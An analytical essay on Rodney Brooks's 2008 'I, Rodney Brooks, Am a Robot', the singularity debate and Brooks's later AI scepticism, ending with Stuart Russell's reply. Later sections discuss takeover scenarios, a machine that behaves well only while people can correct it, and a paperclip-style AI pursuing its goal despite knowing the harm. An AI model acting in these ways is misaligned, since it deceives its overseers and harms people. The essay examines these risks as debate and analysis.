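# Rodney Brooks's 2008 essay "I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot" and his later scepticism about AI

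## Brooks and the singularity debate before June 2008

The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published the roboticist Rodney Brooks's essay "I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot" in June 2008, in a special report on the singularity. Brooks argues that machines will become intelligent gradually, while people add machine parts to their own bodies and brains. He concludes that no separate superintelligence will take over from humanity, because the line between people and machines will have blurred by then.

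Brooks had been making parts of this argument for eight years, first in reply to journalists and later at a conference on the singularity.

### The singularity and its schools

The debate goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. Writers now mostly call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning an intelligence that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a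 lower bar, meaning a machine with the broad range of abilities that a person has, unlike a chess program or a robot vacuum cleaner, which does one job.

The computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's passage and complained that Good had not followed it to its disturbing conclusion. Vinge used the word singularity for the time when smarter-than-human intelligence arrives and changes the world beyond what people can now foresee. He expected the change to be fast, perhaps "in the blink of an eye", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

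Vinge thought AI was only one of several possible routes to the singularity. Computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, biologists might improve the human intellect, or the interface between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman. He thought that building up from people was probably easier than building AI, since evolution had already done the hard part. But he did not think it was clearly safer, because people have millions of years of evolved competitiveness and the first to enhance themselves would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge had therefore listed the merging of people and machines as a route to the singularity seven years before Brooks began to present it as a reason not to fear the singularity.

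The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He extrapolates the exponential growth of computing power and, in a passage quoted in a New York Review of Books review, sets the date at 2045. According to Bailey's *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007), Kurzweil expects people to augment themselves with computer intelligence until they have in effect become the superintelligent AIs, so he doesn't expect a takeover either. Bailey was reporting on a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools: Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's "event horizon" past which nobody can see, and Kurzweil's accelerating change. Brooks's statements before 2008 conflict mainly with the intelligence explosion, and he agreed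 with Kurzweil on a good deal.

### Robots without a map

Brooks joined the MIT faculty in 1984, when only a handful of mobile robots existed. Most of them built a computer model of the room and planned a path through it. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, Brooks recalled that a robot would take some readings, compute for fifteen minutes on a mainframe, move a couple of feet, and start again. If anybody walked through the room in the meantime, the model was wrong. Brooks's first robot without such a model ran on a tiny onboard processor, and on the day he switched it on, it wandered about and avoided the people who approached it.

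The best known of these machines is Genghis, a six-legged robot of the late 1980s that walks rather like a cockroach. It runs on 57 small routines. Wayner (2002) describes one of them in *Flesh and Machines*, a review of Brooks's book of the same name. The routine checks the force on a motor, does nothing if the reading is below 7, and cuts the force by three if the reading is above 11. The gait results from all the routines running at once, in layers that regulate one another, and no single routine contains a plan for walking.

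Brooks concluded from such robots that intelligence depends on having a body that senses and acts in the world, a view roboticists call embodiment. Johnson (2003), in *More machine than flesh*, described this as a reversal of the older order in AI, with perception and action as the foundation and reasoning no longer given the highest status. Brooks admitted that the approach had limits. His robot lawnmower left tufts of uncut grass because it had no map of the lawn and bounced around at random until the battery ran out. Wayner reported critics' objection that small reactive rules work well for insect-like robots but don't scale beyond them.

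Brooks moved on to humanoid robots in the 1990s. Cog had a torso, an arm and cameras for eyes. Kismet, largely the work of his student Cynthia Breazeal, was a head with big eyes and floppy ears. Its program kept a number that its builders labelled loneliness. When the number was high, the vision system ranked skin-coloured things above brightly coloured toys, so the eyes tended to turn to a human face. People responded to even slight cues from the robots. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to computers and was sceptical of Brooks's "creatures", found herself competing with another visitor for Cog's attention.

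In *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?* (2000), Brooks wrote that humanoid robots couldn't tell a vacuum cleaner from an ironing board and had less dexterity than a one-year-old. Two years later, he told Salon in *Flesh, robots and God* that computer vision was still "quite lousy" at things a two-year-old can do, such as telling a cup from a telephone. In the 2008 essay, he turned comparisons like these into a list of requirements for AGI.

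Brooks also helped to found iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and, in those years, the PackBot, a military robot for bomb disposal. By September 2007 customers had bought more than 2.5 million of its home robots, and about a thousand PackBots were in the field, according to Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*. Brooks knew from his own work that these machines were useful but nowhere near general intelligence.

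### The merger argument, 2000 to 2003

Brooks made an early form of the merger argument in 2000, when the website Edge asked its contributors to name the most important unreported story of the day. *People are Morphing into Machines* (Brooks, 2000) began with the question reporters always asked him, whether smart robots would decide that people are useless and take over. He had come to think this would never happen, because there would be no "us" for "pure robots" to take over from.

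Brooks's evidence was mostly medical. Thousands of deaf people could already hear through cochlear implants, which connect electronics directly to nerves. Researchers had begun human trials of retinal chips that gave some blind people simple perceptions. In his own laboratory, Brooks had recently seen a colleague step out of the lift, a double amputee who was human from the knees up and prototype robot from the knees down, with batteries and wiring hanging out. Brooks then turned to changes that people choose. People were starting to have laser eye surgery at the mall. He guessed that schools might fairly soon have to ban pupils from switching on their neural internet connections during the SAT, the American college entrance test, and that not long after that a pupil without a connection might have no chance in the new internet version of the test. He thought cultures would accept such changes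 at different speeds, but that nearly everyone would accept them in the end.

Brooks ended by claiming that the merged "robot-people" will stay a step ahead of the pure robots. His whole argument depends on this, because if pure robots got far ahead, a person with an implant would have as much to worry about as anyone else, even if the word "us" had become vague. But the devices he listed were repairs. A cochlear implant gives a deaf person some hearing, and the robotic legs let a man walk who otherwise couldn't. None of them made anyone cleverer. Brooks was forecasting that such devices would go from repairing people to enhancing them, and would improve fast enough to keep up with the machines.

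Brooks gave the argument a longer treatment in *Flesh and Machines* (2002), a popular book about his robots and where they were leading. Its basic premise, which the title of the 2008 essay also states, is that people are machines. He wrote that the body is a mass of biomolecules that interact according to rules, which is all he meant by a machine. People have emotions and consciousness, so being a machine doesn't rule these out, and an exact copy of a person would have them too. If the copy were changed little by little, it might eventually become something made of silicon and steel that works in the same way.

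Critics objected to the first step in this chain of reasoning. One wrote a chapter titled *Flesh and Machines: The Mere Assertions of Rodney Brooks*, which O'Reilly published. Brooks partly conceded the point, writing that the arguments on both sides come down to "core sets of unshakable beliefs". Even if every step is correct, his argument shows only that intelligent machines are possible, not when they might be built.

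Brooks was cautious about dates in the book. He asked why artificial creatures, both robots and computer simulations, improved for a while and then stopped. Researchers might have a few parameters wrong, be testing their systems in worlds that were too simple, or lack computing power. He favoured a fourth explanation, that biologists and engineers were all missing some piece of mathematics about living things, which he named "the juice". He acknowledged that he had no data for it. He also retold a story of his MIT colleague Patrick Winston about a pet raccoon with very clever hands. Winston had never wondered whether raccoons might one day build a robot raccoon, and Brooks suggested that perhaps people are in the raccoon's position.

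Kurzweil (2002), in *Review of Flesh and Machines*, shows how little he and Brooks disagreed. Both expected computers to match the raw computing power of the brain within a couple of decades. Brooks objected that Kurzweil had no method for producing the software, and that he neglected hormones, neurotransmitters and the role of the body. Kurzweil answered that engineers would get the software by working out how the brain does it, that the chemistry was easier to model than the neurons, and that a roboticist, of all people, should know that machines can have bodies. The last reply is fair, because embodiment as Brooks practised it is a reason to give an intelligent machine a body but doesn't show that such a machine must take a long time to arrive.

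Brooks was more confident about the merger itself. The first chapter of *Flesh and Machines*, which the bookseller Biblio reproduces on its page for the book, predicts that revolutions in robotics and biotechnology would arrive almost together, making machines more like people and people more like machines. On page 236, according to a Stanford page titled *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*, he gave this as a reason not to worry about "mere robots", writing that "We will be taking over from ourselves." He gave a separate reason in the Salon interview, saying that engineers build robots one after another over decades, and that at each step people decide what they like and put in controls against what they don't. The following year, in MIT Technology Review's *Toward a Brain-Internet Link* (2003), he wrote that wireless internet connections to the brain might exist by 2020.

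Reviewers found two gaps. In Times Higher Education's *Now monkeys control robots* (2002), Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading, pointed out that Brooks was only reporting other people's work on implants. He added that Brooks had left out Philip Kennedy at Emory University, whose patients were already using neural signals to move a computer mouse. The omission is embarrassing but helps Brooks's case, since the field was further along than he had told his readers. Johnson's objection is more fundamental. If intelligence really depends on the body, then adding and removing body parts should change the mind, but Brooks had discussed the change only in terms of who controls whom.

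### The 2007 keynote

On 8 September 2007 Brooks opened the second Singularity Summit with a talk called "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". The Singularity Institute held the two-day meeting in San Francisco for an audience of about 600. The science-fiction blogger goatchurch transcribed parts of the talk in *The Panasonic Professor* (2007).

Brooks asked the audience to imagine the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons drift over their city in 1783. In *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, Corwin (2007), who was in the audience, took the point to be that those people had no basis for speculating about aircraft noise or crowded skies. Brooks said Hollywood makes the same kind of mistake when it leaves the world exactly as it is and adds one thing, such as a superintelligent robot in a present-day living room. By the time anyone can build the robot, the living room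 and the people in it will have changed too. He told the audience to notice that he had said "when" the robot would come, not "if".

Brooks extrapolated exponential curves himself. By his formula, as Lamis recorded it, $400 would buy an iPod with 10 × 2^(year − 2003) gigabytes of storage. That gives about 10 terabytes in 2013, which he reckoned was enough for the Library of Congress, and 1.3 petabytes in 2020, enough for every film ever made. (The largest iPod that Apple was selling in 2013 held 160 gigabytes.) He did the same for robot vehicles. In 1978 a robot cart had crossed 20 metres on its own in six hours, and Stanley, Stanford's driverless car, had since covered the whole course of a desert race in about the same time, so the distance had doubled every two years. The course was some 210 kilometres long, which does make about thirteen doublings in 27 years, although the trend rests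 on only two data points. Steady doubling like this illustrates a "period" well, because a great deal changes but not on any particular day.

Towards the end Brooks went through some scenarios for how AI might emerge. He thought that creating an AI by accident was about as likely as accidentally building a 747 in the back yard. He had used the same comparison in the Salon interview against a different fear, that a lone genius would build a Frankenstein robot. It works better there, because a lone inventor lacks the factories and the thousands of colleagues, whereas an AI that surprises its makers could still come out of a large and deliberate project. Vinge had described that possibility in 1993, with researchers who thought they were only "tweaking some parameters".

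Brooks then returned to the merger, predicting that many people would have neural implants and other modifications by the time AGI appeared. HotHardware's *Holy Cow! It's A Computer.!Get In The Car!* quoted him as saying that this would make "who is us and who is them" a different sort of question. He still thought machines should be regulated. After denying reports that PackBots carried machine guns, he said it was time for the Geneva Conventions to address robots that choose their own targets.

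### The Spectrum special report

Nine months later Brooks contributed to IEEE Spectrum's special report. In the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor is scathing about Kurzweil and the hope of living forever by uploading one's mind, and complains that the subject "is too rarely a real argument". To get one, the magazine invited people who, with a few exceptions, had neither embraced nor rejected the singularity. The science writer John Horgan and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote about consciousness, and the economist Robin Hanson wrote about a society transformed by intelligent machines. The nanotechnologist Richard Jones, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann and the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold explained where they thought the singularity's believers were short-sighted. Brooks wrote about the future of machine intelligence. Vinge wrote the closing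 piece and used part of it to answer Brooks.

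## What the 2008 essay argued

Brooks's essay fills four pages of the June 2008 issue. According to the abstract of *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (Brooks, 2008), powerful AI won't come from a sudden "big bang", because it is already "evolving symbiotically with us". Andy Ross's abridgement of the special report, *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), preserves the argument behind that claim. Brooks didn't number his steps, but there are five of them:

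1. People are machines made of biomolecules, so engineers could in principle build human-level intelligence, emotion and consciousness out of something else.
2. AGI will come over many generations of machines, pushed along by ordinary economic and social forces. Machines with human-like cognition and consciousness probably won't exist before 2030.
3. AGI needs four abilities that children have, and building a machine with all four may take 10 years or 100.
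4. People will merge with their machines before any standalone superintelligence exists.
5. People will stay a step ahead of the machines, because they will put the same technology into their own heads and bodies.

### Machines, but perhaps not computers

The essay's first step repeats the premise of *Flesh and Machines*, including the silicon and steel. Brooks mentions only this step when he later summarises the essay in *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles*, a list of his magazine writing. His summary is "We are all machines, and in particular we are all robots", which leaves out the merger.

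Later in the essay, Brooks asks whether some essential aspects of intelligence might not lend themselves to computation, in which case researchers might need a new conceptual framework. This seems to clash with the first step. If a person is a machine that follows rules, and a computer can follow any rules it is given, it is hard to see which aspects of intelligence a computer could not reproduce.

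Brooks deliberately held a mechanistic view of life even though he had come to doubt that the picture of the brain as a network of computers would last. He set out both positions in *Computation as the Ultimate Metaphor* (2008), written when Edge asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about. He began by observing that when biologists explain how two molecules dock, they never add "and then the soul intercedes and gets them to link up". His reason for doubting the computer picture, quoted in *deus ex machina a convenient metaphor* from BCS, the British computing society, was that earlier metaphors for the brain "have not stood the test of time". In a 2019 talk, *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor*, Brooks called himself a "materialist reductionist" but worried that decades of ever-cheaper computing had lulled his colleagues into thinking computation was all there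 is. Two years later, in *cognition without computation*, Brooks (2021) wrote that human cognition "might have nothing whatsoever to do with computation".

The two views are compatible if "machine" is a wider word than "computer". A steam engine is a machine and obeys physical rules, but nobody explains it as a device for doing calculations, and the brain might be similar. The rest of the essay depends on how strong the doubt about computation is meant to be. On a weak reading, computation is just an unhelpful way to describe brains, and researchers who rely on it will make slow progress, as they would if they were missing "the juice". Somebody could still build an intelligent computer that works quite differently from a brain, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping. On a strong reading, brains do something that no computer can reproduce. AGI on a computer would then be impossible, and the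 silicon and steel of the first step would have to be some other kind of device.

Brooks posed the strong reading as a question and gave no evidence for it. The failure of older metaphors is only a weak reason to expect this one to fail. The New York Times' *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* calls the standard arguments against the comparison "pretty weak", including the argument that brains work in parallel and computers one step at a time. The editor of the special report and John Horgan both assumed that the brain is a computer, though Horgan also interviewed the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who suspected that the brain does some of its computing through genes and hormones as well as neurons.

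In his closing piece, Vinge conceded that if people are badly wrong about the nature of thought, that could stop the whole enterprise. But he replied that research towards a singularity covers much more than formal computation. Two of his routes, connecting people closely to computers and improving the brain through biology, start from brains that can already think, so nobody has to know in advance what thinking is. This reply counters Brooks's doubt but does not challenge the merger, since the merger consists of connecting people to computers.

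In the same special report, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi agreed with Brooks that people will eventually build a conscious machine, but argued that it wouldn't need to sense the world or act in it. A dreaming person is still conscious while almost cut off from the world. They thought consciousness depends on how much information a system integrates as a single whole, which they proposed to measure in bits. On that theory, a robot that behaves as if it were conscious might not be, and having a body doesn't settle whether it is. Brooks was as interested in how people would respond to robots, and one of his dreams was to build one that people would feel bad about switching off.

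### Gradual progress and the year 2030

Brooks expected the mildly intelligent systems of the time to lead to slightly better ones, and so on until some of them counted as AGI. He had described this gradual process in his 2007 keynote as a "period, not an event". It is hard to fault as a description of how technology usually develops.

Brooks's argument for gradual progress doesn't exclude a fast ending. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes the passage in which Vinge imagined a research group that tries out variations on its own general theory until one experiment works, and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". Vinge thought this possible because malicious software such as the Slammer worm had spread across the internet in minutes in 2003, and because humans, when they arose, could change things orders of magnitude faster than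 other animals could. His research group could have spent thirty years making the steady progress Brooks describes before its experiment worked. Brooks would need to show that progress stays gradual after machines become good at designing machines, and he doesn't try. He mentions the idea of a feedback loop but replies only that a plausible story isn't certain. He also never says how long his period would last, and economic forces can shorten it as well as lengthen it, because companies that expect to profit from AGI will spend more to get it sooner.

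In 2008 the disagreement over dates was narrow. Brooks strongly suspected that machines with minds like ours wouldn't arrive before 2030. Vinge repeated that he would be surprised if the singularity hadn't happened by 2030. Brooks reported that Kurzweil and his colleagues expected it in two or three decades, or between 2028 and 2038. Someone who expected AGI in 2035 could have agreed with both Brooks and Kurzweil.

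Brooks also raised the possibility that some kind of AGI was already running, without anyone being aware of it, on Google's servers, probably the largest network of computers in the world. At the 2007 Singularity Summit he had asked Peter Norvig, a senior scientist at Google, whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network. Norvig said it had not. Rumours of a secret AGI project at Google were going around at the time, and Norvig had joked about them a few months before the summit when introducing a talk at Google by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel (2007) wrote the joke down from memory in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* Norvig said he had entered "Human-level intelligence" in the company's planning software for the year 2030, after modifying the software to accept a date that far ahead, and that within an hour somebody had added a Macintosh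 version, due 90 days later. Goertzel came away thinking that Google was making no serious effort at AGI.

The question to Norvig fits badly with the 747 comparison that Brooks made at the same summit, since an intelligence that emerged unnoticed on a server network would be the kind of accident he had ruled out. Norvig's answer isn't strong evidence, because nobody would report an AGI that nobody was aware of. Vinge responded to the general idea that a singularity might happen unnoticed by asking which singularity was meant. He thought it was most plausible if humanity, together with its networks and databases, gradually became something superhuman, because there might then be no explicit sign of a superhuman player and people could keep arguing about whether it had happened. If the superhuman being were instead made up of the tiny processors embedded in everyday objects, the world would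 become so strange that denial would be difficult. The research group in the hours-long scenario would presumably be noticed too.

Two other contributors rejected the singularity for reasons unrelated to merging. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, argued that technology isn't accelerating, since his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw far more important inventions arrive than he had. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, thought people would build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly. But he thought a runaway increase in intelligence would never follow, because intelligence comes largely from experience and training and because exponential growth always runs short of resources. Hawkins was directly disputing the feedback loop, the part of the singularity argument that Brooks did not challenge.

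### The four child-level abilities

Brooks listed four abilities that machines still lacked and that any true AGI would need. He described each by the age at which a child has it.

A 2-year-old can recognise objects, and will correctly identify football boots or suede oxfords as shoes even if the child has never seen either. The best computer vision systems of 2008 still made mistakes that no child makes.

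A 4-year-old can hold a conversation despite idioms, irregular grammar, unfamiliar accents, background noise and unfinished sentences, and can even work out what a foreign speaker meant by an ungrammatical sentence and correct it. Brooks judged most of this hard or impossible for the computers of the time.

A 6-year-old has the dexterity to grasp unfamiliar objects, tie shoelaces, pick a playing card up off a table, and feel around for an unknown object in a pocket or bag. A robot in 2008 could do at most one of these things, and only with a specific object.

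An 8-year-old understands that other people know different things. Brooks's example is a girl who sees her mother put a chocolate bar in a drawer. The mother leaves the room, and the girl's brother takes the chocolate. The girl knows where the chocolate is now, and also knows that her mother still thinks it is in the drawer. Brooks wrote that no AI system had the perception across many domains that this requires. (He set the age generously, since most children pass simple tests of this kind by about five.)

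Brooks had been using half of this list for some years. Around 2005, Spinney reported in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* that Brooks's goals were a toddler's object recognition and a 6-year-old's dexterity. He told her that robots had become pretty good at navigation over twenty years, but that none really understood the objects they met outside the laboratory.

The list is useful because people can check it. Whether a machine can tie a shoelace is a much clearer question than whether it is intelligent. Whether AGI needs all four abilities is less clear. Brooks argues that they may have been the foundation from which higher intelligence evolved in people. Even if they were, machines wouldn't necessarily have to acquire abilities in the same order. People who have been blind or paralysed from birth can be excellent mathematicians. In the special report, Intel cofounder Gordon Moore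 doubted that machines would ever match what people do with their fingers and bodies, even if the machines became intellectually more capable than people. Such a machine wouldn't be an AGI by Brooks's definition, but it could still design a better machine, which is all that Good's argument requires.

Brooks's "10 years or 100" puts the four abilities anywhere from 2018 to 2108. The early date is well before 2030, so he must have thought either that a machine could have all four and still lack a human-like mind, or that ten years was possible but unlikely. By giving such a wide range, he was mostly admitting, reasonably, that he didn't know. But the range also weakens the next two steps, because they are about which of two technologies will come first, and he had said that one of them might arrive in ten years.

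### Whether the merger comes first

In his fourth step, Brooks answers the fear of a takeover by repeating his claim from 2000 that there will be no "us" to take over from. He predicts that people will have added sensors and prosthetics to themselves, that robots will have parts made of artificial organic materials, and that the two may share some components.

Part of this argument is only about words, since a hostile superintelligence could harm people with artificial hips and retinas as easily as anyone else. Shared components don't create shared goals either. People are all built from the same parts, yet they have fought each other throughout history. The merger can protect people only if it gives them abilities comparable to the machines' or control over the machines in time.

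As evidence that it will come in time, Brooks points out that people have already started. As in 2000, the existing devices only repaired lost functions, and Horgan's article in the special report shows how far they were from doing more. Electrodes were the only precise way to observe or influence neurons, and surgeons had to insert them through holes drilled in the skull, risking infection and brain damage. Andrew Schwartz of the University of Pittsburgh had trained monkeys to control robotic arms with chips in the motor cortex, but he told Horgan that nobody had any idea how the brain encodes memories. Engineers can hardly add to a person's memory without knowing that.

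### Staying a step ahead

The fifth step is that if people fit every new technology into themselves, they will have whatever the machines have, plus a brain. This assumes that whatever improves machines can be fitted to brains just as quickly, works as well there, and reaches everyone.

How long a merged person stays ahead of machines depends on how quickly improvements in machines reach implants. Suppose, for illustration, that the ability of machines doubles every year and that each improvement takes ten years to reach implants. Implants are then ten doublings behind the newest machines, a gap of about a thousandfold (2^10 = 1,024). Suppose also that a merged person's ability is the sum of their brain's and their implant's. If an unaided brain has ability 1 and the newest machines have ability M, the person's ability is 1 + M/1,024, which is more than M only while M is below about 1.001.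 The person therefore falls behind almost as soon as machines match an ordinary brain. If the lag is only one year, the person's ability is 1 + M/2, and they stay ahead until M reaches 2, a year after machines match an ordinary brain.

These numbers are invented, and real ability isn't a single quantity that doubles. But the illustration shows that the argument can fail even with a short lag if machines keep improving quickly. Slower improvement would make the gap smaller. If machine ability doubled only once every ten years, a ten-year lag would leave a twofold gap. We have good reason to expect some lag, because a company can replace its servers whenever it likes, while an implant needs safety trials and a surgeon.

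In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom attacked the implant route by challenging the assumption that technology will work as well in a brain. *SRG 4*, an online reading group's notes on the book, lists his main reasons, beginning with the health risks. Bostrom cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a control group on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. Patients may accept this for relief from a severe disability, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit first.

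Bostrom doubted that the benefit exists. A healthy person can get most of what an implant would offer by looking at a screen, because the retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second and the visual cortex is very good at making sense of them. Sending in more data wouldn't make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain were upgraded to use it. That would mean replacing nearly the whole brain, and a device that could replace a brain is itself an AGI. At that point, he wrote, "a computer might as well have a metal casing as one of bone." He also thought that downloading knowledge from one brain to another was infeasible because every brain represents concepts in its own way, whereas a program that works on one computer can be copied to a million others.

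Data moved out of the brain much more slowly. Nordmann noted that people could send a computer 2 bits per minute through a brain-machine interface in 2002 and 40 bits per minute, or about five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected such interfaces to be as fast as speech by 2020. He objected that they ignored how hard the user must concentrate to send each bit, and that reducing this effort would require knowing far more about how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

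Surgery may well become safer, so the medical objection is the weakest of these. The objection about the rest of the brain is much stronger, because it would apply even if implants were perfectly safe and free.

Brooks said least about whether the technology would reach everyone. His "we" covers all of humanity, but someone who can't afford an implant, or doesn't want one, gains nothing from other people's implants. That person would have to worry about both the machines and the enhanced people, the "sinister elite" that Vinge had warned of in 1993.

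Brooks's best answer is to give up the idea that the brain has to keep pace. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Bostrom's book, suggests that Bostrom may have dismissed the cyborg route too hastily, and that tiny robots in the bloodstream might one day connect brains to huge amounts of outside computing power. The machines would do most of the thinking, and the brain would supply the values and goals. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, attributes a similar picture to the writer David Brin, in which the computer is an extra layer of cortex and the organic part does the wanting. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) likewise favours adding to the brain over replacing parts of it, because additions are less constrained by the brain's own limits. The lag could then almost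 disappear, because the thinking part would sit outside the skull, where its owner could upgrade it like any other computer.

Brooks's doubt about computation would even help his case here. If brains do something that computers can't, then a person connected to a computer has an advantage that no pure machine can copy, however fast it improves. But this argument requires the strong reading of his doubt, for which he gave no evidence.

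In 2010, Vinge held a more modest version of Brooks's view. He thought that people and their early enhancements had the advantage of moving first, and could keep up with the first events of a singularity and perhaps influence them. He didn't expect this to last, because biology has limits that machines don't. He also didn't think it would be especially safe for people to become vastly more intelligent all at once, since humans are "naturally bloody-minded", though he allowed that it might happen gradually.

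Gradual change would help Brooks's argument most. If progress is slow enough, the lag hardly matters, and people have time to correct their mistakes. But then most of the safety comes from the slow pace, and people without implants would be fairly safe too. If progress is fast, the merged person depends on a machine part far more capable than the brain giving it orders, and somebody has to make sure that it follows them. That is the problem of controlling a superintelligence, which Brooks had expected the merger to avoid.

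## Brooks on AI timelines and AI doom, 2014 to 2026

By late 2014 the press had published a series of warnings about malevolent AI, many from well-known people in technology who did not work on AI. Brooks replied on the website of Rethink Robotics, the factory-robot company he had founded. Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) reprints his post, in which he told readers to relax and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". In 2008 he had said that a machine with the four child-level abilities might take 10 years or 100. His estimates grew longer just as deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began to work.

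Brooks thought that a successfully malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools that could outdo human hands, and enough understanding of people to outwit them. Existing machines had almost none of this. A Roomba that detects dirt rattling in its suction system will circle the spot until the noise dies down, but it can't tell a person from any other obstacle and doesn't know that houses exist. A deep learning system could pick out cats in videos without any idea that a cat is more like a dog than like a salamander. Brooks wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard in 30 years.

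Brooks was better at showing how far machines had to go than how long they would take. His main comparison was with flight, where engineers needed more than a century to get a winged aircraft to land on a branch as a bird does. He also cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions of human-level AI. They found no difference between experts and non-experts, and a strong tendency to put the date 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Brooks concluded that nobody knows and that people "just guess". That is as good a reason to distrust a forecast of centuries as one of 20 years. Without knowing the date, he also could not know that worrying about human-level AI now was "an immense waste of time".

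### The seven deadly sins

Three years later, Brooks (2017) listed his complaints in "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI". He still stood by his 2008 comments on the singularity in IEEE Spectrum, and referred readers to them. Three of the seven errors bear most directly on superintelligence.

One error is to mistake performance for competence. A stranger who gives you good directions in a foreign city can usually also tell you how to pay on the bus, but you can't make the same kind of inference about machines. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) gave the example of chess programs, which beat every human player but can't explain to a pupil why a move is good. In 2017 he added the example of software that could label a photo as people playing Frisbee in a park but couldn't answer what shape a Frisbee is,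 or whether a person can eat one.

Brooks's warning is sound, and people who inferred in 2017 that image labellers understood Frisbees were wrong. But his example is out of date. A present-day chatbot can look at the photo and answer every question on his list, so it was also wrong to infer that machines would need many decades to answer such questions.

Another error is to extrapolate exponentials, which Brooks illustrated with a formula from his own 2007 keynote. The formula had fitted the storage of five iPod models in a row, but it predicted about 160,000 gigabytes for 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. Growth stopped once the device could hold anybody's music collection, because customers had no reason to pay for more. Other exponentials run into physical limits, and some trends, including AI in Brooks's view, were never exponential. He called the success of deep learning "an isolated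 event", thirty years in the making, and said no law fixes how often such events happen. He had been more enthusiastic about exponentials in 2004, when he wrote a column for MIT Technology Review called "The Other Exponentials", about technologies that improve so quickly "it boggles the mind".

This criticism applies more to Kurzweil than to Good, whose feedback loop needs only machines that are better than people at designing machines. Brooks answered Good separately, writing that no program in 2017 could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. That is no longer true. Programming is the field that matters most for whether AI can improve itself, and in January 2026 Brooks himself reported "real progress" in AI coding assistants, though he called the field narrow.

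The third error, which Brooks had described in 2007, is to imagine a single new machine in an otherwise unchanged world. In the film *Bicentennial Man*, for example, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. Brooks argued that long before any superintelligence wanted to get rid of people, there would be less intelligent machines that were first annoying, then grumpy, then belligerent. He expected that by then people would have plenty of experience with such machines and would have changed both the machines and their surroundings.

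In 2007 Brooks had expected the people in the living room to have changed too, with implants in their heads. By 2017 he mentioned a neural connection to the internet only as something the man at breakfast might have had instead of his newspaper. The new version of the argument has the advantage of not requiring implants. But it works only if the early machines misbehave openly, and in ways that teach people how to handle the later ones. A machine that behaved well for as long as people could correct it would give them very little practice at handling bad behaviour.

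Brooks also expected people to have time to adapt, because physical equipment stays in use for decades. Overlooking this was the seventh error on his list. The US Air Force was flying B-52 bombers from the early 1960s and planned to keep them until at least 2040. New factories still used a type of controller introduced in 1968 that imitates electrical relays, and rewiring one took consultants and tradespeople weeks. He thought that an AI trying to take over the world's factories would have to wait for people to do this work. This is a real obstacle to a takeover in hours, but much less of one to a takeover that starts with computers, money and persuasion.

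### Stuart Russell's reply

The most disputed passage in the 2017 essay concerns a machine that harms people without malice. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips turns everything it can reach into paper clips. Brooks quoted a version of this without naming its author, "as an act of generosity". The sentence comes from an essay on Edge, almost certainly by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Brooks answered that no such program could exist in any version of the real world. He argued that a program clever enough to "invent ways to subvert human society" to achieve goals people had given it could not do so "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for them.

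Russell replied in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and IEEE Spectrum printed an article adapted from one of its chapters. In the article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell quotes Brooks accurately and treats the passage as an attack on the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Russell points out that a self-driving car will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver.

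He argues against Brooks that if the best plan for reaching the machine's goal causes problems for people, then people must value something they left out of the goal. The machine may be well aware that its plan causes those problems, but they are "none of its concern" because nothing in its goal counts them as bad.

Brooks wrote that a clever enough program would understand the harm it was causing, and Russell grants that it might, so read literally they hardly disagree on that point. Russell slightly overstates his case when he calls the program Brooks described "inevitable", because that program doesn't understand what it is doing and the one Russell has in mind does. But Brooks's argument works only if the program would stop once it understood the harm. Burglars understand that their victims want to keep their belongings and steal them anyway, and Brooks gave no reason why a program would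 act differently.

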